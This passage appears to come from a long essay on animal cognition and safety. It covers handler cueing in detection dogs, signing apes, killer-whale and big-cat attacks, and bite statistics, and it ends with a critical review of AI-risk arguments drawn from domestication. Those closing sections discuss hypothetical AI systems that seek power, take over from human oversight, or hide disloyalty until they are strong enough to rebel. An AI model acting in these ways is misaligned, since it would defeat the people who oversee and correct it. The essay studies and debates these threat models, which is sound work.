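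Every alert was therefore false. Handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches had none. According to a passage from the study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the total number of alerts did not differ between the conditions, but more alerts fell on the marked places than on the unmarked decoys. The marker therefore changed where handlers reported alerts but not how many. News coverage such as Intagliata's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts* described the result as more false alarms when handlers believed a target was present. That is easy to misread as a comparison with handlers who expected no target. The study had no such group, and its handlers had reason to expect targets in every room.

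The design has other weaknesses. The study relied on handlers' reports of alerts and did not analyse the dogs' behaviour directly. A handler might have cued the dog, or might have seen it pause near the paper and called that an alert. Some dogs may have investigated the paper because it was a new object that someone had just handled. Without real targets, the study also can't show how often these teams would have been right.

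DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, knew of no earlier follow-up to the study by Lit and colleagues. They objected that Lit and colleagues had told handlers a target was present, whereas handlers at work are usually unsure. They asked 20 professional and 39 sport teams to search three areas, with one target in each of the first two and none in the third. Half of the handlers knew that there were two targets and one empty area, and the others knew only that there were three areas.

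Whether handlers knew the number of targets made no significant difference to false alerts. But when the handlers of sport teams did not know it, the teams searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer, and the dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often.

The result is weak evidence against cueing, because the two groups of handlers reported similar expectations of finding something in the third area. Many teams had missed a target, so even informed handlers could reasonably think that one remained. Only eight informed sport handlers had found both targets and could be certain that the last area was empty, and two of them still called a false alert there. Overall, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams called a false alert in that area. Nobody has yet shown how many of these false alerts are due to the handler and how many to a dog that wants its reward after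 a long search.

### A dog's alert as grounds for a search

In the United States, police need probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence, to search a car without a warrant. The Supreme Court decided in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that letting a dog sniff the outside of a car during a lawful traffic stop is not itself a search. If the dog alerts, the alert can give police probable cause to search the car. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, expected research on cueing to make judges more sceptical, and pointed out that a claimed alert does not always justify a search.

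In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how to establish a drug dog's reliability. Florida's highest court had required records of how often a dog's alerts in the field had led to drugs. The Supreme Court rejected that as a fixed requirement, partly because a dog may correctly smell drugs that are no longer there. It held that certification or good results in training can be enough, but that defendants can challenge the quality of the tests and argue that an officer cued the dog, knowingly or not.

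How much an alert should count depends on two rates:

odds after the alert = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alert rate).

Suppose that one car in ten contains drugs. The professional teams in DeChant and colleagues' study found about 58% of targets and gave false alerts in 40% of empty areas. An alert from such a team would raise the chance of drugs only from 10% to about 14%. If the false-alert rate were 5%, the same alert would raise it to about 56%. The study involved only 20 professional teams, which searched rooms for many kinds of target, so these figures do not describe police dogs in general, but they do show why a court needs to know a dog's false-alert rate.

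Cueing makes the problem worse, because an alert is supposed to be evidence independent of the officer's suspicion. If the suspicion helped produce the alert, a judge who counts both is counting the same hunch twice. A certificate is good evidence only if the dog earned it in tests where some areas were empty and the handler didn't know where the drugs were. If the handler did know, even a perfect score could have come from unintended cues, as Hans's correct answers did.

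### Rats labelled bright or dull

A handler's expectations can also affect an animal's performance even when the handler doesn't cue the right answer. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 psychology students five ordinary laboratory rats each. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. Over five days of ten trials each, the supposedly bright rats chose the correct arm of a simple maze an average of 2.3 times a day, and the supposedly dull rats 1.5 times.

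The students with "bright" rats also said they handled them more, and more gently. A calm rat probably explores a maze more readily, so the rats may really have performed differently. Generous scoring could equally explain some of the gap. In 1968 Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed studies of experimenter expectancy and argued that many had not clearly demonstrated it, so the usual size of the effect is uncertain. But the possibility is a serious problem for any experiment that compares selected with unselected animals, including the Novosibirsk fox experiment, if the person scoring the animals knows which is which.

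### Nim and the question of prompting

In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team at Columbia University taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned about 125 signs, and his teachers recorded thousands of combinations that looked like simple sentences. Terrace at first thought Nim was using grammar. He changed his mind after studying videotapes, which showed that Nim often repeated signs his teacher had just made and that only about 12% of his utterances were unprompted. The teachers' notes had recorded what Nim signed but mostly not what the teacher had signed just before.

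Terrace saw similar prompting in films of other signing apes, including Washoe, whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner had trained. The Gardners and other researchers objected that Nim had dozens of teachers and spent much of his time on drills in a bare room, which encouraged imitation. A later study by Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Page Yeager supported part of this objection, finding that Nim signed spontaneously much more often in relaxed conversation than in drills.

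The Gardners had also tested their chimpanzees' vocabulary with pictures that the person reading the signs could not see. The chimpanzees named the pictures correctly far more often than they would have by chance, so prompting is unlikely to explain all of the apes' signing. Prompting is a much stronger objection to claims that the apes produced sentences, because the vocabulary tests covered only single signs.

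### Dogs with word buttons

Some pet owners now teach dogs to press buttons that play recorded words. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* reports that dogs pressed some pairs of buttons more often than they would by chance, and did not just copy their owners. It argues that owners probably did not prompt each press, because there were so many presses. But Hans also gave many answers, so a large number does not rule out cueing. The pattern could also arise if owners respond more eagerly to combinations that make sense to them.

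Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, tested comprehension more directly. A person spoke a word or pressed its button, and observers recorded what the dog did next. The dogs responded appropriately to words for play and going outside, whether their owner or a stranger produced them, but not reliably to words for food. This is good evidence that dogs can connect a recorded word with an event without help from their owner's body language, but it doesn't show that they use buttons to hold a conversation. One listed affiliation is FluentPet, which sells the buttons, so independent replication would be useful.

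### How to remove the cues

In a double-blind test, neither the handler nor anyone else the animal can see, hear or smell knows the right answer. This is hard to arrange. In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between searches that a judge watched and searches they called double-blind. But in the latter, the judge still knew where the target was and stood in the room facing a wall. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary judges don't give cues.

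A handler who doesn't know where a target is hidden can still expect there to be one, so testers also need to vary the number of targets, include searches with none, and keep the number from the handler.

Another solution is to put the person out of sight. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words. The owner waited with Rico in one room and asked him to fetch objects from another, so nobody could cue him by glancing at the right one. Rico brought the correct object in 37 of 40 trials.

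A machine can reduce handler cues further by choosing the sample, recording the response and releasing the food. It gives no facial or postural cues, but it may introduce others, such as a motor that sounds different when the machine presents a target. Testers can check for this by running the machine with every sample empty.

Removing the handler can also change how a dog performs. *You Are Not My Handler!* reports that nine detection dogs found fewer targets with a second handler than with their usual one, and three did not work for the second handler at all. In *Insights from the field*, a handler said that a dog, unlike a gun, does not work the same for anyone who uses it. A test without a handler can show what a dog can smell, but police rely on the dog and handler together, so they also need blind tests of the pair.

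Tests of good behaviour also need to control for cues from the handler. In 2003 Josep Call and colleagues found that dogs forbidden to take food took more of it when the person left the room, turned away or closed their eyes than when the person was looking at them. An owner who tests obedience while standing over the food would overestimate how well the dog behaves when nobody is watching.

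## Attacks by trained and domesticated animals

Years of good behaviour are weaker evidence that an animal is safe than owners often assume. Montecore, a white tiger in a Las Vegas magic show, had performed about 2,000 times without incident before he attacked one of his owners in 2003. If the risk of an attack had been 1 in 2,000 at every show, he would still have had about a 37% chance (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰) of completing 2,000 shows without one. Such a record is good evidence that the next show will go well, but much weaker evidence that the animal will get through a whole career without an attack. This matters most for animals that can kill someone in a single attack.

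### Tilikum and Kasatka

SeaWorld, an American chain of marine parks, trained its killer whales by operant conditioning. Trainers rewarded them with fish, rubdowns and play, and ignored their mistakes. Harsh training, which some studies link to aggression in dogs, is therefore not an obvious explanation for the whales' attacks. Trainers also taught most of the whales to ignore people in the water unless someone signalled to them.

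SeaWorld took extra precautions with Tilikum, a killer whale that had been caught in the wild and weighed about 12,000 pounds, twice as much as the average adult at its parks. In 1991, a part-time trainer at a Canadian park slipped into a pool that Tilikum shared with other whales, and drowned after he grabbed her. SeaWorld bought him the next year and never let trainers swim with him. New staff got a "Tili Talk" warning that they might not survive a fall into his pool, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's 2012 decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Sea World of Florida, LLC*. Only the most experienced trainers worked with him, from the poolside or from ledges in shallow water.

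On 24 February 2010, SeaWorld trainer Dawn Brancheau lay down on a ledge a few inches under the surface during a show. The orca Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling onto his back, but he pulled her into the pool, and she drowned. Her colleagues slapped the water and sounded an underwater tone to call him away, but he ignored both and kept her in the pool for about 45 minutes. SeaWorld's staff testified that she had followed the rules and that he had shown no warning signs.

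Kasatka, a whale at the San Diego park, gave a clear warning in 1999 when she tried to grab a trainer's hands and feet during a show. The trainers ended the show early, and a vice-president criticised them for drawing attention to the incident and letting the whale control the show. In 2006 Kasatka seized the same trainer by the foot and repeatedly held him underwater over about eight minutes. He escaped with puncture wounds and a broken bone.

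After an investigation, California's workplace-safety agency wrote that trainers prepared "not for 'if' an attack will happen but 'when'" (Los Angeles Times, 2007). SeaWorld called the findings speculative and said that 40 years without a death at the park had proved its methods very safe. The agency then retracted two documents (Thompson, 2007, *State Water Agency Suspends Dives While February Deaths Investigated*). In December 2009, two months before Brancheau's death, a whale that SeaWorld had lent to a Spanish park killed a trainer.

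Experts disagreed about why Tilikum attacked. SeaWorld's expert thought he had grabbed Brancheau's floating hair out of curiosity and then played with her. But the park's head of animal training testified that trainers had worked beside Tilikum with loose ponytails for 19 years, and a security officer reported seeing him take her arm. David Duffus, a biologist who studies wild killer whales, testified for the government that the attack resembled about 100 hunts he had watched. But whales may use similar movements in play and in hunting, so the resemblance doesn't show why Tilikum attacked.

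Confinement is another possible cause. All four known human deaths involving killer whales happened in pools, and no wild killer whale is known to have killed anyone. However, people are seldom within reach of wild whales, and Duffus attributed the danger to proximity.

### SeaWorld's incident reports

SeaWorld began writing incident reports in 1988, after one whale landed on another that a trainer was riding. By the end of 2009 it had 100 reports of whales behaving unpredictably, and 12 of those reports involved injury or death. The list was incomplete. Trainers reported incidents themselves, the manuals gave no rule for when to do so, and a senior manager, Chuck Tompkins, admitted that "we missed a few".

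Tompkins estimated that SeaWorld could predict its whales' behaviour with more than 98% accuracy. He multiplied 20 whales by ten sessions a day over 22 years to get 1.6 million sessions, and compared this with 12 injuries. The judge, Ken Welsch, gave the figure no weight. Tompkins had counted moving a whale to another pool as one session, the same as a 20-minute show. He had also ignored close calls and left out a serious injury in 2007 and both recent deaths.

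The figure also doesn't follow from his own numbers. Twelve injuries in 1.6 million sessions would mean that more than 99.999% of sessions passed without an injury. But if 2% of sessions had gone unpredictably, there would have been four such sessions a day across the parks. Injuries can therefore be very rare even when animals often behave unpredictably, especially if trainers usually get out of the way in time.

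SeaWorld tended to explain each failure as a mistake by the trainer. Its report form included a question about whether the employee had contributed to the incident, and staff in California suggested dropping it because the answer was always yes. Von Osten had similarly excused Clever Hans's mistakes as stubbornness. Blaming the trainer for every attack would rule out treating any attack as evidence against the training.

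Trainers constantly rehearsed the signals for calling whales away, and rewarded whales for responding to them more than for almost any other behaviour. Yet the whales did not respond as trained in any of four serious incidents that Welsch examined, including both deaths. One manager had written in 2004 that he could not recall a whale responding to such a signal in an incident of this kind. The rehearsals showed only that whales came when called during ordinary sessions, not during an attack, when a trainer's life depended on it.

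### Why the court accepted barriers

After Brancheau's death, the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to a recognised hazard. EHS Today's *OSHA Cites SeaWorld $75,000 Following Animal Trainer's Death* quotes OSHA's area director, who argued that employers should minimise contact with wild animals whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict. Welsch agreed that trainers needed a barrier or a minimum distance during shows, but he reduced the proposed fine for this violation from $70,000 to $7,000 because he did not consider it wilful.

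SeaWorld appealed to the D.C. Circuit and lost in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014). It had argued that training already controlled the danger and that the trainers had accepted the risk inherent in the work. The majority answered that SeaWorld's own reports described whales attacking without warning signs and ignoring emergency procedures. It also held that employers are legally responsible for safety, whatever risks their employees accept.

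Barriers were practical, because SeaWorld already used them with Tilikum, who could still perform almost all his routines. They also work without anyone knowing why a whale attacks, since a trainer who stands far enough from the pool is safe whether the whale is playing or hunting.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He compared the whale shows to football and motor racing, whose participants willingly accept danger, and asked who should decide when a risk is too high. His argument was against regulating the risk and gives no evidence that the whales were safe. The ruling is not a scientific finding either, because the judges had to accept the earlier findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

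### Travis the chimpanzee

Sandra Herold of Stamford, Connecticut, raised the chimpanzee Travis from the age of three and a half weeks. He appeared in television commercials, could dress himself and use the toilet, and slept in her bed. In February 2009, when he was 14, he got out of the house, and Herold's friend Charla Nash came to help bring him back. He attacked Nash as she got out of her car, severely injuring her, and a police officer shot him.

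Herold had received several warnings about Travis. In CBS News' *Chimp Who Mauled Woman Once Bit Another*, a woman said that Travis had bitten her hand in 1996 and that she had complained to Herold and the police. After Travis escaped into traffic in 2003, an animal-control officer spoke to Herold about the danger. Herold listened but concluded that Travis had never shown any capacity for violence, according to Lee's profile of him in *New York Magazine*. The head of a primate sanctuary said that Herold answered her warning with "You don't know my Travis."

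Four months before the attack, a state biologist called the situation "an accident waiting to happen" in a memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Connecticut biologist raised red flag about Travis the chimp* (2009). Senior officials chose not to fight for custody of the chimp, which their commissioner called a local celebrity. In *Statement of David I. Cohen*, the prosecutor who decided against charging Herold found no record of an earlier attack and no evidence that the state had passed its concerns on to her. He concluded that nobody had made her aware of the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the animal-control officer's account.

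Nobody established why Travis attacked. Police heard that he had Lyme disease, but the post-mortem found no illness that would explain the attack. Herold had given him the anti-anxiety drug Xanax shortly before, and its effect is unknown. The primatologist Frans de Waal told the Stamford Advocate that the attack was typical of how chimpanzees treat strangers. Nash had met Travis many times, but Herold said that Nash had a new hairstyle and a different car and was holding a toy in front of her face, so he may not have recognised her.

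Travis's age probably mattered too. Lee notes that chimpanzee actors are all young, because adults are much stronger and less predictable. Travis was smaller and immature during many of the years he behaved well, so those years were a poor guide to how he would behave as an adult. SeaWorld's managers had noticed that their male whales also became less consistent as they approached adolescence.

### Montecore the tiger

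Siegfried Fischbacher and Roy Horn performed with big cats for decades. On 3 October 2003 Montecore, a tiger weighing about 380 pounds, seized Horn by the neck on stage and dragged him off. Horn survived but was partly paralysed. CBS News' *Roy Horn Tiger Mauling Case Closed* reports that federal investigators never found the cause of the attack. The tiger had been fed on schedule, and a vet who examined him afterwards thought he seemed normal.

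The people on stage gave conflicting accounts of the 2003 attack. Chris Lawrence, a handler, blamed Horn in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Siegfried and Roy’s handler disputes version of 2003 tiger attack* (2019). Horn usually walked the tiger, Montecore, in a circle if it left its mark, but that night he turned it with his arm, which Lawrence thought confused it. Lawrence also said Horn's relationship with the tiger had weakened. The performers insisted in Good Morning America's *Siegfried and Roy open up about the trainer who blamed duo* (2019) that Horn had suffered a stroke and that Montecore was trying to help him.

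The investigators' report did not adopt the rescue story, and animal experts disputed it at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack by Tiger Not Accidental, Experts Say*. A stroke wouldn't prove the story, because the bite damaged an artery that supplies the brain and could have caused the stroke.

Fischbacher said there had been no earlier incidents. *Cat People* (Stark, 2009) reports that another of the pair's tigers paralysed a worker on their estate in 1985, and that the man thought it had been playing, but this is a weak source for such a serious claim. The lack of a barrier between the cats and the audience is much better documented. A federal official who had watched an earlier show said the cats could easily have jumped into the crowd.

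### Deaths by species

Domesticated animals kill far more people than captive whales or tigers do, but they are far more numerous. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 468 deaths of people bitten or struck by dogs between 2011 and 2021, including 81 in 2021. The country had roughly 85 million dogs, so the rate that year was about one death per million dogs.

A CDC report identified 21 deaths caused by cattle in Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska between 2003 and 2008. Bulls acting alone caused ten of the deaths, although bulls make up only about 2% of American cattle. Cattle would probably look more dangerous if farmers did not castrate or slaughter most males young. About a third of the deaths involved an animal that had been aggressive before.

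Horses are harder to assess. Australian coroners' records for 2000 to 2010 include 77 deaths involving horses, 33 involving cattle and 27 involving dogs. Most of the horse deaths resulted from falls, not attacks. Australia also has no reliable count of its horses or of the hours people spend riding.

The data on elephants are even poorer. A widely repeated estimate from the early 1990s is that elephants killed about one handler a year in North America, out of perhaps 600. This estimate doesn't come from an official register, and there is no complete count of deaths among the much larger number of mahouts in Asia.

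| Animals | Human deaths | Approximate number of animals | Deaths per million animals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle, four US states, 2003–2008 | 21 | 20 million | 0.2 |
| Dogs, United States, 2021 | 81 | 85 million | 1 |
| Elephants, North America, about 1990 | About 1 a year | Several hundred | More than 1,000 |
| SeaWorld's killer whales, 1988–2010 | 2 | 20 | About 4,500 |
| Horses, Australia, 2000–2010 | 77, mostly falls | No reliable count | Unknown |

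The whale figure is based on only two deaths, so the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher. The rates also aren't adjusted for how much contact people have with the animals. A pet dog spends hours a day with its family, while many beef cattle rarely come near people. Per hour of close contact, dogs would look safer than they do here and cattle more dangerous.

The comparison is very different for injuries than for deaths. In a survey from 2001 to 2003, Julie Gilchrist and colleagues estimated that dogs bit 4.5 million Americans a year, and that about 885,000 of the bites needed medical care. With about 62 million dogs at the time, that is 1.4 such bites a year per 100 dogs. SeaWorld's 12 recorded cases over 22 years, with about 20 whales, come to 2.7 a year per 100 whales. The whales' record is incomplete and people's exposure to the two animals differed, but the rates are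 of the same order of magnitude.

Attacks by SeaWorld's whales were far more likely to be fatal than dog bites are. The whales killed about one person for every six they injured, while tens of thousands of dog bites are treated for each person killed by a dog. Much of dogs' good safety record therefore comes from how little damage most of them do when they bite, rather than from how rarely they bite.

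### Why breed comparisons are unreliable

In 2000 Jeffrey Sacks and colleagues reported that pit bull-type dogs and Rottweilers were involved in more than half of the fatal attacks they studied in the United States. They warned against reading this as a measure of risk, because nobody knew how many dogs of each breed there were.

The dogs' breeds are also often uncertain. Gary Patronek and colleagues examined 256 deaths between 2000 and 2009 and could reliably establish the dog's breed in only about 18% of them. Julie Levy's team at the University of Florida asked shelter staff to identify dogs by sight. Individual staff members labelled between 0 and 48% of the dogs with no pit bull ancestry as pit bulls.

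Such errors can make a breed look dangerous when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of dogs belong to a breed that bites as often as any other, and that witnesses wrongly name this breed in 10% of bites by other dogs. Out of 1,000 bites, witnesses will blame the breed for its own 60 and for 94 by other dogs. It will seem to bite about two and a half times as often as the average dog.

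Owners also differ in how they keep their dogs. In Patronek's cases, 76% of the deaths involved dogs kept apart from normal family life, and 84% involved unneutered dogs. If people who want a guard dog prefer certain breeds and chain them in the yard, the effects of breed and treatment are hard to separate. Breeds may still differ, and a large dog will do more harm than a small one with the same temperament. But ancestry doesn't reliably predict how an individual dog will behave, as the mixed litters of fighting-dog breeders show.

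### Training, breeding and physical restraint

Training made dangerous behaviour rare in individual whales. Duffus, the government's expert, accepted that SeaWorld's methods worked but said they did "not work all the time". Training didn't make the whales weaker, and once one stopped responding to signals, the trainer in the water had almost no protection.

Breeding made aggression towards people less common in whole populations. The best evidence comes from the Novosibirsk foxes, since the tame and unselected lines lived under similar conditions. Death rates are a much less direct test, because dogs differ from killer whales in size as well as ancestry. Still, a dairy cow weighs more than three times as much as the tiger Montecore did, so weakness can't be the whole reason cattle kill so few people. Farmers have also bred from the calmer animals for thousands of years, though fences and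 castration also reduce deaths.

People can often stop a dog attack. In 87% of the dog-bite deaths that Patronek and colleagues studied, no able-bodied person was there to intervene, which suggests that having someone there often prevents a death. Leashes and muzzles limit the harm before anyone has to step in. But when the orca Tilikum attacked his trainer, Dawn Brancheau, a team of professionals with nets and alarms could not free her in time.

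Keepers of other powerful animals have also moved towards barriers. Elephants were never domesticated, largely because they breed slowly, so handlers had to rely on taming and training. In 2014 the American zoo association began requiring its members to keep a barrier between elephants and staff during most routine work. In 2025, however, OSHA again cited SeaWorld for letting employees work in close contact with a whale, and proposed a fine of $16,550.

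## What writers on AI have argued from domestication

Writers on AI risk use animals to support opposite conclusions. Some compare an AI system to a chimpanzee that may turn on its owner, and others to a dog. One real animal is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, but to show that AI is likely to behave the same way, a writer needs animals that resemble AI systems in whatever produced the behaviour.

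### A baby chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared AI to a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers decided how Google Maps should behave and wrote the code for it, but AI developers find their systems through an automatic search and don't understand the result.
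2. AI systems are therefore more like animals that people have bred or raised.
3. A chimpanzee raised from infancy can charm a whole neighbourhood and still attack someone, because it has impulses that people don't share or understand.
4. So an AI system that has always behaved well may also turn out to be dangerous.

Cotra expects AI systems to share most human concepts, just as a chimpanzee probably understands objects much as people do, but she worries about the systems' goals. In her version of the story, the chimpanzee kills the person who was like its parent. In a similar documented case, a chimpanzee named Travis attacked his owner's friend, but this doesn't show how likely AI systems are to turn on people.

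Matthew Barnett replied in 2024 that a golden retriever would have been an equally valid choice, and suspected that Cotra had avoided it because it would have undermined her thesis. He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows that misalignment is possible, but not that it makes misalignment plausible. He also pointed out that researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers select AI systems for it.

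Cotra's phrase "breeding or raising" covers two different processes. Raising a chimpanzee at home doesn't change its inherited impulses, but breeding can. Her comparison is therefore close only if AI training is like an upbringing and leaves the system's underlying impulses unchanged.

One reader objected that the retriever is the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, slowly and incompletely. Diamond's count of large mammals partly supports this. But people never bred most of the undomesticated species for tameness, and developers can copy software whenever they like, so they face no obstacle like the cheetah's reluctance to mate in captivity.

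A more relevant figure would be the share of populations strictly selected for friendliness that became friendly. The Novosibirsk foxes and rats did, but nobody has counted all the attempts, and failed ones may have gone unpublished.

The way writers choose examples also affects how much the examples prove. In general,

odds after the example = odds before it × P(example | AI is dangerous) / P(example | AI is safe).

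If a writer would have mentioned a chimpanzee whether or not AI was dangerous, the reader learns nothing about the risk from the example. The same is true of an optimist who would have mentioned a retriever either way.

Barnett recommends looking for every relevant case before estimating how often something happens or, preferably, arguing from facts about AI itself. He expects people to shape AI systems deliberately, train them on human data and inspect them constantly. A critic replied that this forecast also depends on intuition, which is harder to examine than an explicit analogy. Another suggested that writers present a competing analogy alongside their own and explain where AI falls between the two. Cotra herself called analogies "really leaky" and wanted experiments that could distinguish between the possibilities, so she and Barnett disagree less about method than their dispute over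 chimpanzees suggests.

### Natural selection and contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue from evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject its conclusion but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The argument from evolution has four premises:

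1. Natural selection favoured the humans who passed on the most copies of their genes.
2. It gave them desires that usually led to that result, such as the desire for sex, rather than a desire to spread their genes.
3. Once people had contraception, they could satisfy the desire without producing the result.
4. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce a measured error, also rewards results without specifying what the system should want.

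They conclude that developers who train an AI system to behave well will not get a system that wants what they want.

Contraception proves that selection for one result can produce a mind that wants something else. But the claim in the book's title is much stronger, and it requires gradient descent to closely resemble natural selection. Lawfare called the central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled how hard alignment is.

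Quintin Pope, one of the critics listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, disputes what the example of contraception shows. People today learned their habits from birth in modern surroundings. In his view, comparing them with ancient humans therefore means comparing two separately trained systems, not watching one system fail in a new place.

A defender of the analogy answered that genes, shaped by ancestral conditions, correspond to the trained network, and that later learning is more like a small adjustment. Which version fits better depends on how much of what people want comes from their genes and how much from experience, and the example of contraception isn't enough to determine that.

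### Breeding as the closer comparison

A post on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, argues that developers have more in common with breeders than with natural selection. The author of *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reasons as follows:

1. Breeders choose the traits they favour and the conditions in which their animals live. Nobody makes those choices in natural selection.
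2. AI developers also make both choices. They pick the text a system learns from, design its training tasks and decide what to reward.
3. Breeding for good behaviour towards people has produced many breeds of dog that hardly ever attack unprompted.
4. Careful developers can therefore hope for a similar result.

The author thinks developers may even do better than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network in response to each example. A language model can also represent complicated ideas that no dog's genes encode, such as what people want from a companion. The author accepts that a model may understand such an idea without acting on it.

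The evidence from dogs is weaker than the post suggests. The post says breeding produced dogs' oxytocin response to human faces, but the response may come from living with people. It also overlooks how much dogs' safety record depends on most bites being mild. The Novosibirsk fox experiment would have supported the argument better because it included a comparison line that was not bred for tameness.

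Choosing the selection criterion helps only if the criterion captures what the breeder wants. Individual egg counts failed to do that for Muir's hens, so an accurate comparison with breeding need not be reassuring.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also prefers the comparison with breeding. He imagined breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, and thought this would quite likely work across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he expected it to fail only at abilities far beyond those of people today.

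A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, replied with the example of the tiger. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so the tiger's orange coat hides it from them, though people see it clearly. Natural selection didn't remove this flaw because deer couldn't see it. By the same reasoning, developers can remove only the faults their tests detect, and an AI system may differ from what they intended in many more ways than a dog can.

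A critic objected that a faulty system isn't necessarily likely just because many faulty systems would pass the tests, since neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit the data. The staff member accepted this tendency but doubted it was strong enough, because nobody knows how to choose data for which the simplest pattern is the intended one. The tiger example shows that selection can leave a fault hidden, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in AI, which depends on how networks learn.

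### A superintelligence with a dog's psychology

The LessWrong post argues that a dog's good nature would probably not be enough in a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. A superintelligent dog might create better owners, who loved it and played with it more than humans could. It might then ignore people, alter them by force or kill them while building a world for dogs and their ideal companions. The post suggests that breeders could prevent this by improving the dog's values as its intelligence grew.

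This caveat revives much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Breeders wanted a dog that serves people, but they may have got one that wants affection, food and play, which people happen to provide. Because people are still the best source of all three, owners can't easily tell which kind they have. A dog's devotion to its owner, however sincere, is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if it had much better alternatives, though the example doesn't show that a superintelligent dog would replace us.

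### A change that breeders never faced

A defender of the comparison with evolution argues that breeding leaves out the most important event in the human story:

1. Early humans had few ways to change their surroundings, and their desires mostly led to children.
2. Technology gave them many more options, including better ways to satisfy the same desires.
3. An AI assistant has few options too, but a more powerful system might be able to take over or run its own technology.
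4. Some of those options will almost certainly suit its preferences better than human oversight does.
5. Its good behaviour as an assistant is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave with that power.

No dog has ever gained the power to overrule its breeders, and feral animals have moved into new surroundings without gaining control over people. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat dogs as evidence about superintelligence, although they may still be useful evidence about systems that people can switch off.

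The fourth premise is too strong. If a system wanted people to stay in charge, being able to take over would not give it a better option. The dispute is over whether training can reliably produce that preference, so neither side can assume the answer.

The same writer argues that nobody can test for this change in advance. Giving the system a little power at a time would not reliably reveal it, because a general who would rebel with a whole army may not rebel with one battalion. A capable system might also not believe developers who tried to convince it that it had a chance to take over.

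Small tests still provide some evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one general in five is disloyal, and that 30% of disloyal generals would rebel with a single battalion. The chance that a general who returns his battalion is disloyal is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 15%.

The test has reduced the risk from 20% to 15%. If every disloyal general were patient enough to wait for an army, the test would not have reduced the risk. Breeders have an easier task because, as far as anyone knows, foxes don't work out what breeders are selecting for and hide their aggression until they are released.

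### Making owners responsible

Philosophers have also used domestication to ask who should answer for what AI systems do. Luise Müller, in *Domesticating Artificial Intelligence* (*Moral Philosophy and Politics*, 2022), calls the presence of animals in human society "the original value alignment problem". She opposes building moral machines, a project she thinks faces a dilemma. Engineers who aim for full moral agency will fall short, because machines can't reflect on whether moral rules are right. But if they settle for machines that merely apply rules, they leave out what lets human morality correct itself.

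Her alternative starts from the premise that animals can't question moral rules either, yet people live and work safely with many of them. People breed and train animals to follow human rules, and hold owners responsible for any damage. Müller concludes that people can treat AI agents similarly. Humans should set the rules and bear the liability, with stricter limits on agents that act more independently or deal with vulnerable users. If owners can't keep a system safe, society can ban it, as it bans some dangerous animals.

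Her argument about responsibility doesn't need a close analogy with domestication. If an AI system can't bear responsibility, there is a good case for holding the people who built or deployed it responsible. American courts reasoned similarly about SeaWorld, whose whales were not domesticated.

Müller's claim that domestication solved the alignment problem for animals depends on the comparison between animals and AI, and it is open to doubt. Fences, castration and slaughter account for much of the safety that she attributes to breeding and training. She also described AI agents as capable only in limited domains, which doesn't fit today's general-purpose systems well. Liability works best when the owner can pay for the harm and learn from it, so it would be little help after a disaster that nobody could repair.

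Müller also assumes that AI systems have no interests, so humans may keep all the benefits of working with them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she thinks it very plausible that existing systems already deserve considerable moral concern. If Cotra is right, the ethics of keeping animals, including owners' duties to their animals, would apply to AI more fully than Müller intended.

### Selfish machines and feral AI

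Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates because of them.
2. Competing AI systems meet these conditions, since companies copy successful designs and drop the others.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
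4. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish and seek power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His three conditions (variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction) also cover breeding, in which people decide which individuals reproduce. But the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, which nobody directs. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek by not breeding from aggressive ones.

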